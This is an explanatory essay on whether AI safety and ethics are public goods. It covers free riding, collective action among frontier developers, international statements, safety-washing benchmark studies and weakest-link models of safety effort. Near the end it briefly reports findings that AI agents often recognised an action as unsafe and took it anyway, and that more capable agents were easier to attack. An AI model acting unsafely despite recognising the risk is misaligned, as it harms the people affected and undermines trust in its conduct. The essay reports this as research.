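# Whether AI safety and ethics are public goods, and how industry incentives shape their supply

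## What a public good is and why markets supply too little of it

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. Clean air, street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Markets tend to supply less of these goods than people jointly want, because each person can wait for someone else to pay. Economists have long used the idea to argue about what governments should fund. More recently, several international statements have described artificial intelligence (AI) safety as a global public good.

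The idea matters for AI because a small number of private companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models and largely decide for themselves how much to spend on preventing accidents and treating people fairly. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may under-provide safety because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Whether this is true, and for which kinds of work, depends on who benefits from the spending and whether anyone can exclude others from the benefit.

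### Four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and non-rival otherwise. Bread is rival because Bob can't eat a slice that Sally has eaten. A radio programme is non-rival because any number of people can tune in. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who haven't paid, and non-excludable if that is impossible or too expensive to be worth doing. A good can have either property without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

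| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea | Public good: clean air |

A cinema can keep out people without tickets, even though one more viewer in a half-empty hall takes nothing from the rest. Fish in the sea are the opposite case, since no one can easily fence off the sea, but a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to others.

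Paul Samuelson, the American economist whose 1954 paper made the theory mathematical, defined his "collective consumption goods" by non-rivalry alone. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave, who first used it in 1969 and published this table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. The two properties cause different problems. Non-rivalry means that turning a user away is wasteful, since serving that user would take nothing away from the others. Non-excludability means that a seller has no way to make users pay.

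Few real goods fit neatly into one category, and a good can move from one category to another. *Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of radio, which was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners who had not paid. Law matters as much as technology. A fence, for example, keeps people off a field mainly because a court will back the owner. The economist Stephen Enke objected to Samuelson in 1955 that most of what governments supply, such as roads, hospitals and libraries, gets worse as more people use it. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts that Samuelson conceded the point and answered that he had described an extreme case, with most real cases lying somewhere between it and the purely private good. For AI, then, the useful question is how far a particular kind of work has each property.

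Non-excludability also has the drawback that people cannot opt out. A citizen who would prefer more or less national defence has to live with the level that exists, and someone who would accept more risk from AI in return for faster progress cannot choose that level of risk for herself alone.

### Externalities and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is a negative externality. Pollination by a beekeeper's bees is a positive one, because the neighbour's orchard benefits whether or not the neighbour buys honey. Supplying a public good creates positive externalities, but not everything that creates them is a public good. Pollination, for example, is to some extent rival, because bees working in one orchard can't pollinate another at the same time.

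Free riding means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a radio station that costs 150 and that Bob and Sally each value at 100. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and each would come out 25 ahead if they split the cost. But Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 by paying nothing and only 25 by splitting the cost. If she doesn't, he gains nothing by keeping his money but loses 50 by paying for the whole station. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

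Markets may still supply some of a public good. *The Free Rider Problem*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the case where nobody produces the good from the case where some people produce it, but inefficiently, because others hold back. Frontier developers do spend money on safety, so they are more likely to supply too little of it than none. People are also less calculating than Bob and Sally. Many contribute because they want to think well of themselves or avoid disapproval, though in experiments this motive weakens as groups grow. But people are also reluctant to be the "sucker" on whom everyone else free rides, which can stop them from contributing even when it would benefit them.

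### Samuelson's condition

How much of a public good is enough? With bread, each person buys until one more loaf is worth no more to her than its price, and total demand is the sum of the loaves. With a public good everyone receives the same quantity at once, so the thing to add up is the value that each person places on one more unit. Supply is right when

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

where G is the total amount of the good, MB₁ to MBₙ are the marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each of the n people affected) and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. Samuelson wrote the condition in terms of how much of a private good each person would give up for a little more of the public one, but the logic is the same. A lone contributor i stops earlier, at MBᵢ(G) = MC(G), because the other people's terms do not enter its calculation. Under-supply means provision below the level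 at which the last unit's benefit to everyone equals its cost.

Suppose four developers share an interest in safety, perhaps because a disaster at any one of them would reduce public trust in them all. Each developer gains 2√G from total safety spending G, the rest of the public gains 12√G, and each unit of spending costs 1. The square root gives diminishing returns, so quadrupling spending only doubles the benefit. The gain per unit from a small increase in spending is the derivative, which is 1/√G for each developer and 6/√G for the rest of the public.

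| Who decides | Benefit counted | Stops when | Total safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | 2√G | 1/√G = 1 | 1 |
| The four developers jointly | 8√G | 4/√G = 1 | 16 |
| Society as a whole | 20√G | 10/√G = 1 | 100 |

Developers acting separately supply 1, whereas 16 would maximise their joint profit and 100 would be best for everyone affected. The developer gap is the shortfall from 1 to 16, and the society gap is the shortfall from 16 to 100.

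These gaps call for different remedies. Developers lose money by leaving the developer gap open, since raising their total spending from 1 to 16 would increase their combined benefit, net of cost, from 7 to 16. They would all sign a contract to pay 4 each, provided it was enforceable. Without enforcement, a developer that quietly stopped paying would cut the total from 16 to 12, but it would lose only about 1.1 in benefit while saving 4.

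No such contract closes the society gap. Raising the total from 16 to 100 would cost another 84 and bring the developers only 48 more, so they would end up 36 worse off if they paid for it themselves. The public would gain 72, bringing the total benefit to 120 and making the increase worth its cost. But even if every developer honoured the contract, the total would stay at 16. Raising it further requires money from outside the industry, or a rule that obliges developers to spend more than their joint profit would justify.

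The example uses invented numbers and favorable assumptions. A unit of spending counts the same whichever developer pays for it, and none of the four loses customers by spending more than its rivals. The example also assumes that everyone knows what safety is worth to everyone else, though in practice nobody knows the 12 in 12√G. This last assumption troubled Samuelson, because people who expect to pay according to the value they state have reason to understate it. In Hammond's reading, Samuelson's model implies that markets and voluntary contributions both fail to find the right level, and it leaves no workable alternative.

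### Small groups and the member that pays alone

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot. The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general theory. Olson (2008) points out in *collective action* that if ten identical members share an interest, each receives a tenth of the benefit of acting on it, and if a million do, each receives a millionth. The same pattern appears in the example of the four developers if their combined benefit stays at 8√G but is divided equally among a different number of companies. Two companies acting separately would supply 4, and ten would supply only 0.16.

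Small numbers help in another way, since each member can see what the others do and has reason to bargain. In the same article, Olson expected two large firms to keep bargaining until they reached the outcome that was best for both. Olson (1965) was less hopeful in his earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action*, where he held that small groups may well provide themselves with a collective good but tend to provide too little of it without some special arrangement. For the four developers, any outcome between 1 and 16 therefore remains possible. The public's prospects are worse because the people who would gain from closing the society gap are numerous and scattered, each with a tiny stake. Olson thought such groups were the least likely to organise at all.

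More of the good gets supplied when one member has much more at stake than the others. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even if that member has to pay the full cost. Had Bob valued the radio station at 160, he would have built it alone, and Sally would have listened for free. The four developers are already a privileged group in a weak sense, because any of them would buy the first unit alone. Suppose one developer has much more to lose from a disaster than the rest, so that it gains 5√G and the other three gain √G each. Their combined benefit is still 8√G. The large developer now buys 6.25 units and the other three pay nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small". The developer gap shrinks from 15 to 9.75, but the society gap stays at 84 because the large developer counts only its own benefit.

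Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to states. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and the rest of the world would benefit too. They add that powers acting separately may also push one another to race, which would undo some of the safety each had supplied.

Companies that compete in a market can still have a common interest as a group. Olson noted that firms seeking a higher price want as few rivals as possible, because one firm's extra sale is a sale lost by another, but the same firms welcome every ally when they lobby for a tariff. In the example, safety resembles the tariff. An agreement among three of the four developers would still raise the total to 9 and leave each member better off than with no agreement. The fourth developer would do best, with a benefit of 6 at no cost, compared with a net benefit of 4 if it joined.

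### What counts as AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is work to prevent AI accidents, misuse and loss of control, including catastrophes. It includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, studying how they work internally and building safeguards against malicious use. AI ethics is work on fairness, privacy, accountability and the treatment of people affected by AI systems. An equity measure is a rule or design choice meant to reduce unequal treatment or outcomes between groups, such as requiring a company to check its hiring software for bias against women before using it.

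Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between AI safety and AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation then count as safety problems, as do terrorism and runaway AI systems. They contrast this definition with narrower ones that reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. They think the choice matters because a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts policymakers hear. Even on their broad definition, some ethical work falls outside safety. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others are not naturally questions about harm, and accountability aims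 mainly at justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

Their case for judging every effort against harm on its merits is strong, but the narrower usage is more practical for economic analysis. Although lowering the chance of catastrophe and deciding one person's loan fairly may both prevent harm, they could differ a good deal in who benefits and whether anyone can be excluded. Using a single word for both would hide those differences.

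### Good for the public, or a public good?

Something can be good for the public without being a public good, which must be non-rival and non-excludable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, tax-funded health care is good for the public, but the treatment itself is close to a private good because a clinic could turn away people who had not paid, and an hour a surgeon spends on one patient is not available to another. People can still free ride on such a scheme by dodging the tax that pays for it. An AI system that reads medical scans well may also save many lives, but hospitals pay for access to it. That makes it closer to a club good, and its maker has an ordinary commercial reason to supply it.

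Calling something a public good explains why a market may supply too little of it, but does not show that more of it would be worth the cost. A firework display is as non-rival and non-excludable as national defence, and a town may reasonably decide that it is not worth the money. A public good for one group can also impose costs on others. A tariff on imported grain is a public good to grain farmers, because all of them enjoy the higher price whether or not they lobbied for it, but everyone who buys bread pays for it. A measure can deserve support without being a public good. If hiring software rejects qualified women because they are women, the case against it rests on the wrong done to them, and would be just as strong if fairness in hiring turned out to be a private good.

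## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

The usual argument that AI safety is a public good is that people benefit from the safe operation of AI systems without having to pay, and there is no limit to how many can benefit. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage AI training data, makes this argument.

1. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is non-rival.
2. It is also non-excludable.
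3. Developers bear the cost of lowering the risk.
4. So developers lower it by less than everyone affected would want.

### Testing the premises

Non-rivalry is easy to accept. If a safeguard makes it harder to use a model to design a pandemic virus, the protection it gives people in Lagos doesn't reduce the protection it gives people in Lima.

Whether a developer can exclude anyone from protection depends on how far the harm would spread. Preventing a pandemic also protects people who didn't pay for it. But if the harm would stay within a single hospital, a developer can sell protection to that hospital and not to others. Blomquist and colleagues also ask about a mixed case, in which a company patents a safety technique or keeps it secret so that others can't use it, but a failure would still hurt everyone.

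Developers pay for their own safeguards, which take staff time and computing power and can delay a launch, but they may recover the money from customers who want a safer product. Governments and philanthropists also fund some safety work. The incentive to invest in safety depends on how much of the benefit returns to whoever paid. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives two reasons why it may not return. Buyers may be unable to tell how safe a product is, so they won't pay more for a safer one, and some of the people a product harms never bought it. Better information would not solve the second problem, because even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for a stranger's protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incentives to invest in safety are also weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

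Nearly all the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. A safeguard that halves this chance costs $2 billion. On average, it saves the world $50 billion (0.001 × $50 trillion) but saves the developer only $0.5 billion (0.001 × $500 billion), since a company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer that counts only its own losses won't buy the safeguard. These numbers are invented, but the same gap between the world's savings and the developer's exists whenever the possible damage far exceeds the company's value.

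The argument doesn't show how large the shortfall is. That depends partly on what some theorists call the "safety tax", which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as the possibility that safe AI costs much more to produce than AI prone to accidents. If the safeguard in the example had cost $0.4 billion, the developer would have bought it out of self-interest. A measure that also improves the product may earn the developer more than it costs.

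AI safety also differs from the radio station that Bob and Sally failed to build. Nobody was made worse off by the lack of a station, but a developer that neglects safety leaves other people worse off, because it created the risk by building the model. Its safeguards are more like a filter on a factory chimney. Economists can describe the missing filter as an undersupplied public good or the smoke as an excessive externality. Both descriptions lead to the same ideal amount of filtering, but they suggest different answers about who should pay for it.

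### Six things that count as safety

The argument above concerns the risk of catastrophe, but people also use "AI safety" for three other kinds of goods: the work that lowers that risk, the tools and staff involved, and products that work as they should.

| | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of global catastrophe | No | No | Public good |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public good |
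| Unpublished safety methods | No | Yes | Club good, if several developers share them |
| Testing tools | Software no, test questions partly | Depends on the licence | Public good or club good |
| Product that behaves reliably for its buyer | Partly, since each use takes computing power | Yes | Largely private |
| Computing power and specialists | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Published safety research is a public good for much the same reasons as other science. It is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and competitors can read it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied for these reasons. It adds that if a government required developers to join a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders, they would in effect be entering a joint venture to fund such research. Published research is still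 not equally useful to everyone, because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, the expertise needed to apply it remains concentrated in a few institutions.

A developer that finds a better way to stop its model from helping with weapons can keep the method to itself or share it with chosen partners. The secrecy excludes other developers but not the public, who are safer whenever a company uses the method. So a club good can help supply a public one. But developers outside the club must either do without the method or pay to reinvent it, even though letting them use it would have cost nothing. This waste may be temporary. Blomquist and colleagues expect safety knowledge to spread eventually despite intellectual property protections, partly because AI researchers often post papers and code openly.

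Training data raises the same problem. If a developer collects and publishes examples that teach a model to behave more safely, its rivals get them for free. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes public collection of such data for this reason. It adds that spending longer collecting the data plausibly makes a developer less competitive, though this depends on how much customers care about safety.

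Testing tools are harder to classify. Any number of developers can run the same open-source testing software, and Blomquist and colleagues include such tools among the things that keep their value when widely shared. Test questions can lose value once they circulate, because a model may learn the answers in training, which makes the test less informative for everyone. Testers therefore have a reason to keep some questions secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

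Reliability mostly benefits the buyer. If a coding assistant stops deleting its customers' files, its maker can charge them for the improvement, so companies already have a profit motive to do much of this work. Some reliability also protects people who paid nothing for it, such as pedestrians when a driverless car brakes on time.

Computing power and specialists are private goods even when they are used to produce a public good. A chip running a safety test can't train another model at the same time, and a researcher who joins one company is no longer available to another. Governments may still have good reason to pay for them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses subsidising computing power for academics and non-profit groups, on the expectation that most of them would prioritise public goods and socially beneficial technology. It also recommends oversight,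 because poorly supervised grants in other fields have sometimes funded unjustifiably risky research.

### What international statements call the good

In a March 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, Blomquist and colleagues compared four documents from 2024 that use the language of global public goods to discuss AI. They found that the documents apply the phrase to quite different things.

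Prominent Chinese and Western scientists issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) after meeting in Venice in September 2024, as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Blomquist and colleagues read the statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public good, but the scientists seem closer to treating a lower risk of catastrophe as the good and the protocols as a way to achieve it. They warn of catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity, and recognise safety as a global public good because the risks are global. They also call for international funds for independent safety research. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, quotes a version that sets the eventual target at a third of AI research and development, while the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives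 it as "a significant fraction".

In the same month, 21 AI researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in connection with a meeting at the United Nations. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the public good in the declaration is scientific knowledge, and the signatories do begin with the need for a shared understanding of AI. But the principle that mentions a public good, as listed in Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration*, is "Fostering AI as a global public good", and GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* also presents AI itself as the good. A model that only paying customers can use is not a public good, so the principle makes more sense as an aim than as a description. That aim could conflict with the aim of the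 Venice scientists, because wider access to powerful AI can increase the risk of misuse.

The other two documents are broader. A Chinese working report, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 and hosted on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, covers reliability and fairness as well as safety. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the public good it describes is the capability to govern AI, which countries can improve by learning from one another's policies. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, is broader still. Blomquist and colleagues find several layers of public goods in it, including technical safety, scientific knowledge, institutional capacity and infrastructure, but the passage they quote applies the phrase only to pooled scientific knowledge. Knowledge easily passes the two-part test, while infrastructure mostly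 fails it because computing power and trained staff are rival and excludable.

Later statements have often used "public good" to mean the public interest. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes Singapore's hope that AI developments "will serve the global public good". The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), signed by former presidents and prime ministers and by AI scientists, calls on governments to stop companies from putting profit before public safety. Its signatories want "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects, which would make the term still harder to fit into one category. It is not an official government text. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has more official weight because 91 countries and international organisations endorsed it. But according to CADE's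 *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, it is voluntary and covers matters such as the adoption of AI, skills and energy demand.

"Digital public goods" are another category. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) starts from Samuelson's definition, but examines whether AI systems can meet a separate standard adapted to digital technology, and how that standard might need to change if they can't.

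Countries and companies can cooperate on safety research without agreeing on whether it is a public good. Euronews (2025) reported that leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended a conference in Singapore with representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The conference produced a shared list of research priorities on assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them.

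### When safety work also makes AI more capable

The IDAIS scientists asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This assumes that safety can be separated from capabilities, which Blomquist and colleagues doubt is always possible. They describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which many safety measures need advanced AI to work or produce insights that make AI more capable. A country that shares such a measure may help its rivals build stronger systems.

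They list some safety work that they think can be separated from capability work:

- tools that detect harmful content or discriminatory patterns
- testing protocols
- plans for responding to incidents, and standards for documentation
- tools for auditing and explaining what a system does
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

They list other work that remains closely tied to capabilities:

- alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that requires an advanced understanding of AI
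- evaluations that require sophisticated reasoning by an AI
- improvements in reliability
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily check

The boundary is less clear than the lists suggest, since testing appears on both. The authors cite interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as research that could make AI both easier to oversee and more dangerous, but they later include interpretability tools among the work that developers could credibly separate. These claims may be compatible, because a rival would learn little about building models from a tool that shows an auditor why a model refused a loan, but could learn a lot from a discovery about how models reason. What a particular result would let its readers do therefore matters more than its field.

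Sharing can therefore increase risk even when the shared method works. Suppose a technique reduces the chance of a serious accident by 20% for each system that uses it, but publishing it lets developers deploy 50% more such systems. The expected number of accidents becomes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was. Lower catastrophic risk would still be a public good, but publishing this technique would reduce its supply.

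Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing some results selectively or through trusted intermediaries. This would deliberately turn a potential public good into a club good. Careful developers outside the club would lose access along with careless ones, so secrecy has to be justified by what the particular method would reveal.

### Safety-washing

If the same work can improve both safety and capabilities, a developer can present ordinary product work as safety work. Critics call this safety-washing. It needn't involve a lie, since the product may well score higher on a safety test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily this could happen with the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in use at the time.

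They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce each model's results to a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They ranked the models by capability and by results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. All the safety scores were set up so that a higher score meant a safer model.

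| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
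| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities and training compute. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model, which it already had commercial reasons to do. But more capable models also contained more knowledge that could help with weapons, and someone would have to pay to remove that knowledge or restrict access to it. Most of the benefit would go to people who never bought the model, so a public-goods shortfall is most likely here, and it could grow even while the average safety score rose.

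How closely calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues found that across language models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, but only a 20.1% correlation with another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

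Ren and colleagues suggest that companies safety-wash to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure, and that researchers do it to get grants. They add that some work counts as safety research mainly because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They also describe a misuse of a benchmark that could be an honest error. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal prejudice, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

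A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Some dangers shrink as models improve, and, as Ren and colleagues argue, safety researchers should spend their time on those that don't. The correlations also come from a particular set of models, now more than two years old. If the more capable models in that set were usually newer and had received more safety training, capability and safety scores would correlate even if capability had no effect on safety.

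Two later studies support part of the finding and complicate the rest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, but it followed reasoning ability more closely than it followed other measures of bias. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

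Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same stated subject often disagreed, and that the scoring format could predict agreement between benchmarks better than the subject did. These findings weaken the idea that each benchmark measures either "safety" or "capability". They caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean a test is bad, because something like bias may have several parts that don't vary together.

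*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. One test asks a model to judge whether an agent acted unsafely. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell some safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. Overall accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, had a correlation of 0.71 with a common benchmark of knowledge, while the ability to recognise safe behaviour had a correlation of only 0.16. For the first nine models tested, the correlation between recognising safe behaviour and the knowledge benchmark had been 0.85, which is a good reason to distrust conclusions from a handful of models.

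The evidence on whether more capable agents are more dangerous is also early. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary results from several benchmarks in which more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. It also reports that agents often recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, so a model can pass a test of safety knowledge and still act unsafely.

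### Does a shared good mean shared blame?

Another objection is that calling AI safety a public good may lead people to treat it as everyone's responsibility, and the few companies and states that build the most capable AI systems may then escape blame for risks they created. Blomquist and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They cite criticism of climate agreements that imposed uniform duties for a problem that countries had caused unequally. Fairness between rich and poor countries was central to that dispute. They also warn that companies might invest less in safety research if others expected them to share the results while still paying for the work.

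Even when everyone benefits from safety, the companies that create the risks can still be held responsible for them. Everyone in a town benefits from clean air, for example, but the town can still make a factory pay for the filter on its chimney. The IDAIS scientists call safety a global public good, and they also want frontier developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems won't cross agreed red lines. The Elders likewise describe AI as a shared global challenge while asking governments to regulate the companies.

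The objection is stronger as a warning about politics. A company that doesn't want to pay for safeguards could say that safety is a shared responsibility and that governments should contribute first. That argument is reasonable for basic research, since any developer can use it and no single company is to blame for the shortage of it. The argument is much weaker for the safeguards on the company's own model, which are needed only because the company built it.

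Blomquist and colleagues see an advantage in starting with local and national rules, which can clarify who is responsible before countries try to agree on a global system. Nuclear safety largely developed this way. The accident at the Three Mile Island power plant first led to safety improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards.

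## How total safety depends on each developer's effort

The example of the four developers assumed that each unit of safety spending adds the same amount to the total, whichever company pays for it. Some kinds of safety don't work this way. If three companies hold the same dangerous model, a thief needs to break into only one, so better security at the two most secure companies won't help. If one company finds a way to make AI systems safe and publishes it, the others can use it even if they found little themselves.

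The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed such cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a 1983 article that he corrected in 1985. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, used the same distinctions to explain why countries supply some global public goods and not others. His chapter appears in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), a volume from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods.

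### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the efforts of three developers, and let G be the resulting level of safety. Suppose the most careful developer puts in 8 units of effort, the next 5 and the least careful 2.

| | Formula | Safety at 8, 5 and 2 | With one more unit from the most careful | With one more unit from the least careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | G = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | 16 | 16 |
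| **Weakest link** | G = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Best shot** | G = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways safety can depend on individual efforts. If every builder strengthens the same wall, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height, safety depends on the lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest matters. Barrett's examples of the three cases are cutting greenhouse gas emissions (sum), eradicating a disease (weakest link) and knowing how to make a polio vaccine (best shot).

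Under the weakest-link rule, the most careful developer's last six units of effort add nothing to total safety. If it put one of them into the least careful developer's safeguards instead, total safety would rise from 2 to 3.

Many real cases lie between these extremes. For those between the sum and the weakest link, Hirshleifer ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives the larger ones less weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 2, 5 and 8 give a total of 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5. An extra unit of effort adds 1 to the total if it comes from the least careful developer, but 0.25 if it comes from the most careful. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls these cases "weaker link" and their counterparts near the other extreme "better shot".

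### How developers respond to one another

The table holds each developer's effort fixed, but in practice developers react to what others do. Suppose that 8, 5 and 2 are now the levels of safety that each would pay for if the others supplied none. Each unit still costs 1, and the three developers gain 2√(8G), 2√(5G) and 2√(2G).

If efforts add up, the developer that wants 8 supplies all 8. The other two then have more safety than they would have supplied themselves, so they contribute nothing, and the total is 8 instead of 15. Varian shows that whenever each unit of effort costs a developer the same amount, the developer with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the others free ride.

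Free riding fails under the weakest link, because a developer that does less than the others lowers the level of safety for itself too. Doing more than the least careful developer adds no safety, so each one matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it wants for itself. Nobody goes above 2, and they may all stop lower. If each expects the others to stop at 1, it can do no better than to stop at 1 as well.

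The obstacle here is a lack of trust, which a developer can help overcome by moving first. Varian finds that if the others can see the first mover's effort before they choose, they all end up at 2. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about players who can commit in advance to a rule for responding to others, and it favours the rule of matching the lowest effort. Secrecy makes agreement harder. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when participants don't know one another's costs, even the best outcome they can reach separately is inefficient.

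Under the best shot, one developer supplies the good and the rest wait, but the supplier may not be the one that wants it most. The developer that wants 8 units has a net gain of 8 if it supplies them itself, but 12.6 if its rival supplies 5 and it supplies none. The rival also prefers to wait, so either may end up supplying the good, and for a time neither may. In a *Book Review* of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) similarly argues that even when one country could profitably act alone, its leaders would rather another capable country paid.

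Experiments fit this theory fairly well. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants choose in turn. The results strongly supported the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest link and highest under the best shot. These games leave out competition for customers, which AI companies also face.

The way efforts combine also changes the size of the two gaps. In the original example, four identical developers each gained 2√G and the rest of the public gained 12√G.

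| | Developers separately | Developers jointly | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum or best shot** | 1 | 16 | 100 |
| **Weakest link** | 1 at most | 1 | 6.25 |

Under the weakest-link rule, one more unit of safety requires a unit from each of the four developers, so it costs 4. Jointly, the developers would stop at G = 1, where 4/√G = 4, and they can reach that level by matching one another. If they trust each other, the developer gap disappears. Society would stop at G = 6.25, where 10/√G = 4, so the society gap remains.

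### Accident risk

The total risk of a major accident is roughly the sum of each developer's risk. Suppose each of three developers has a 2% chance of causing a major accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one developer reduces its own risk to zero, the chance is still 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. That developer has removed about a third of the total risk at its own expense, and its rivals benefit as much as anyone.

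How much one developer can reduce the total risk depends on its share of that risk. A total risk of 5.9% could also come from one developer with a risk of 5% and two with 0.5% each. If the riskiest developer eliminated its risk, the total would fall to about 1%.

The combined risk also depends on whether the developers' systems fail independently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the safety of different companies' systems can be correlated even if the companies don't coordinate. If all three developers relied on the same flawed method, and it failed for all of them in the same years, the combined risk would be 2%. If one developer then fixed its own system, the combined risk would remain 2%, because the other two would still fail in those years.

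### Security of dangerous models

Security comes closest to the weakest link when several developers hold models that are equally useful to a criminal, because a thief will look for the easiest target. If any developer publishes such a model for anyone to download, security elsewhere no longer keeps that capability from criminals. But if the most careful developer has a uniquely dangerous model, its security matters whatever the others do. Thieves may also misjudge which developer is easiest to rob, so security is often closer to Cornes's "weaker link".

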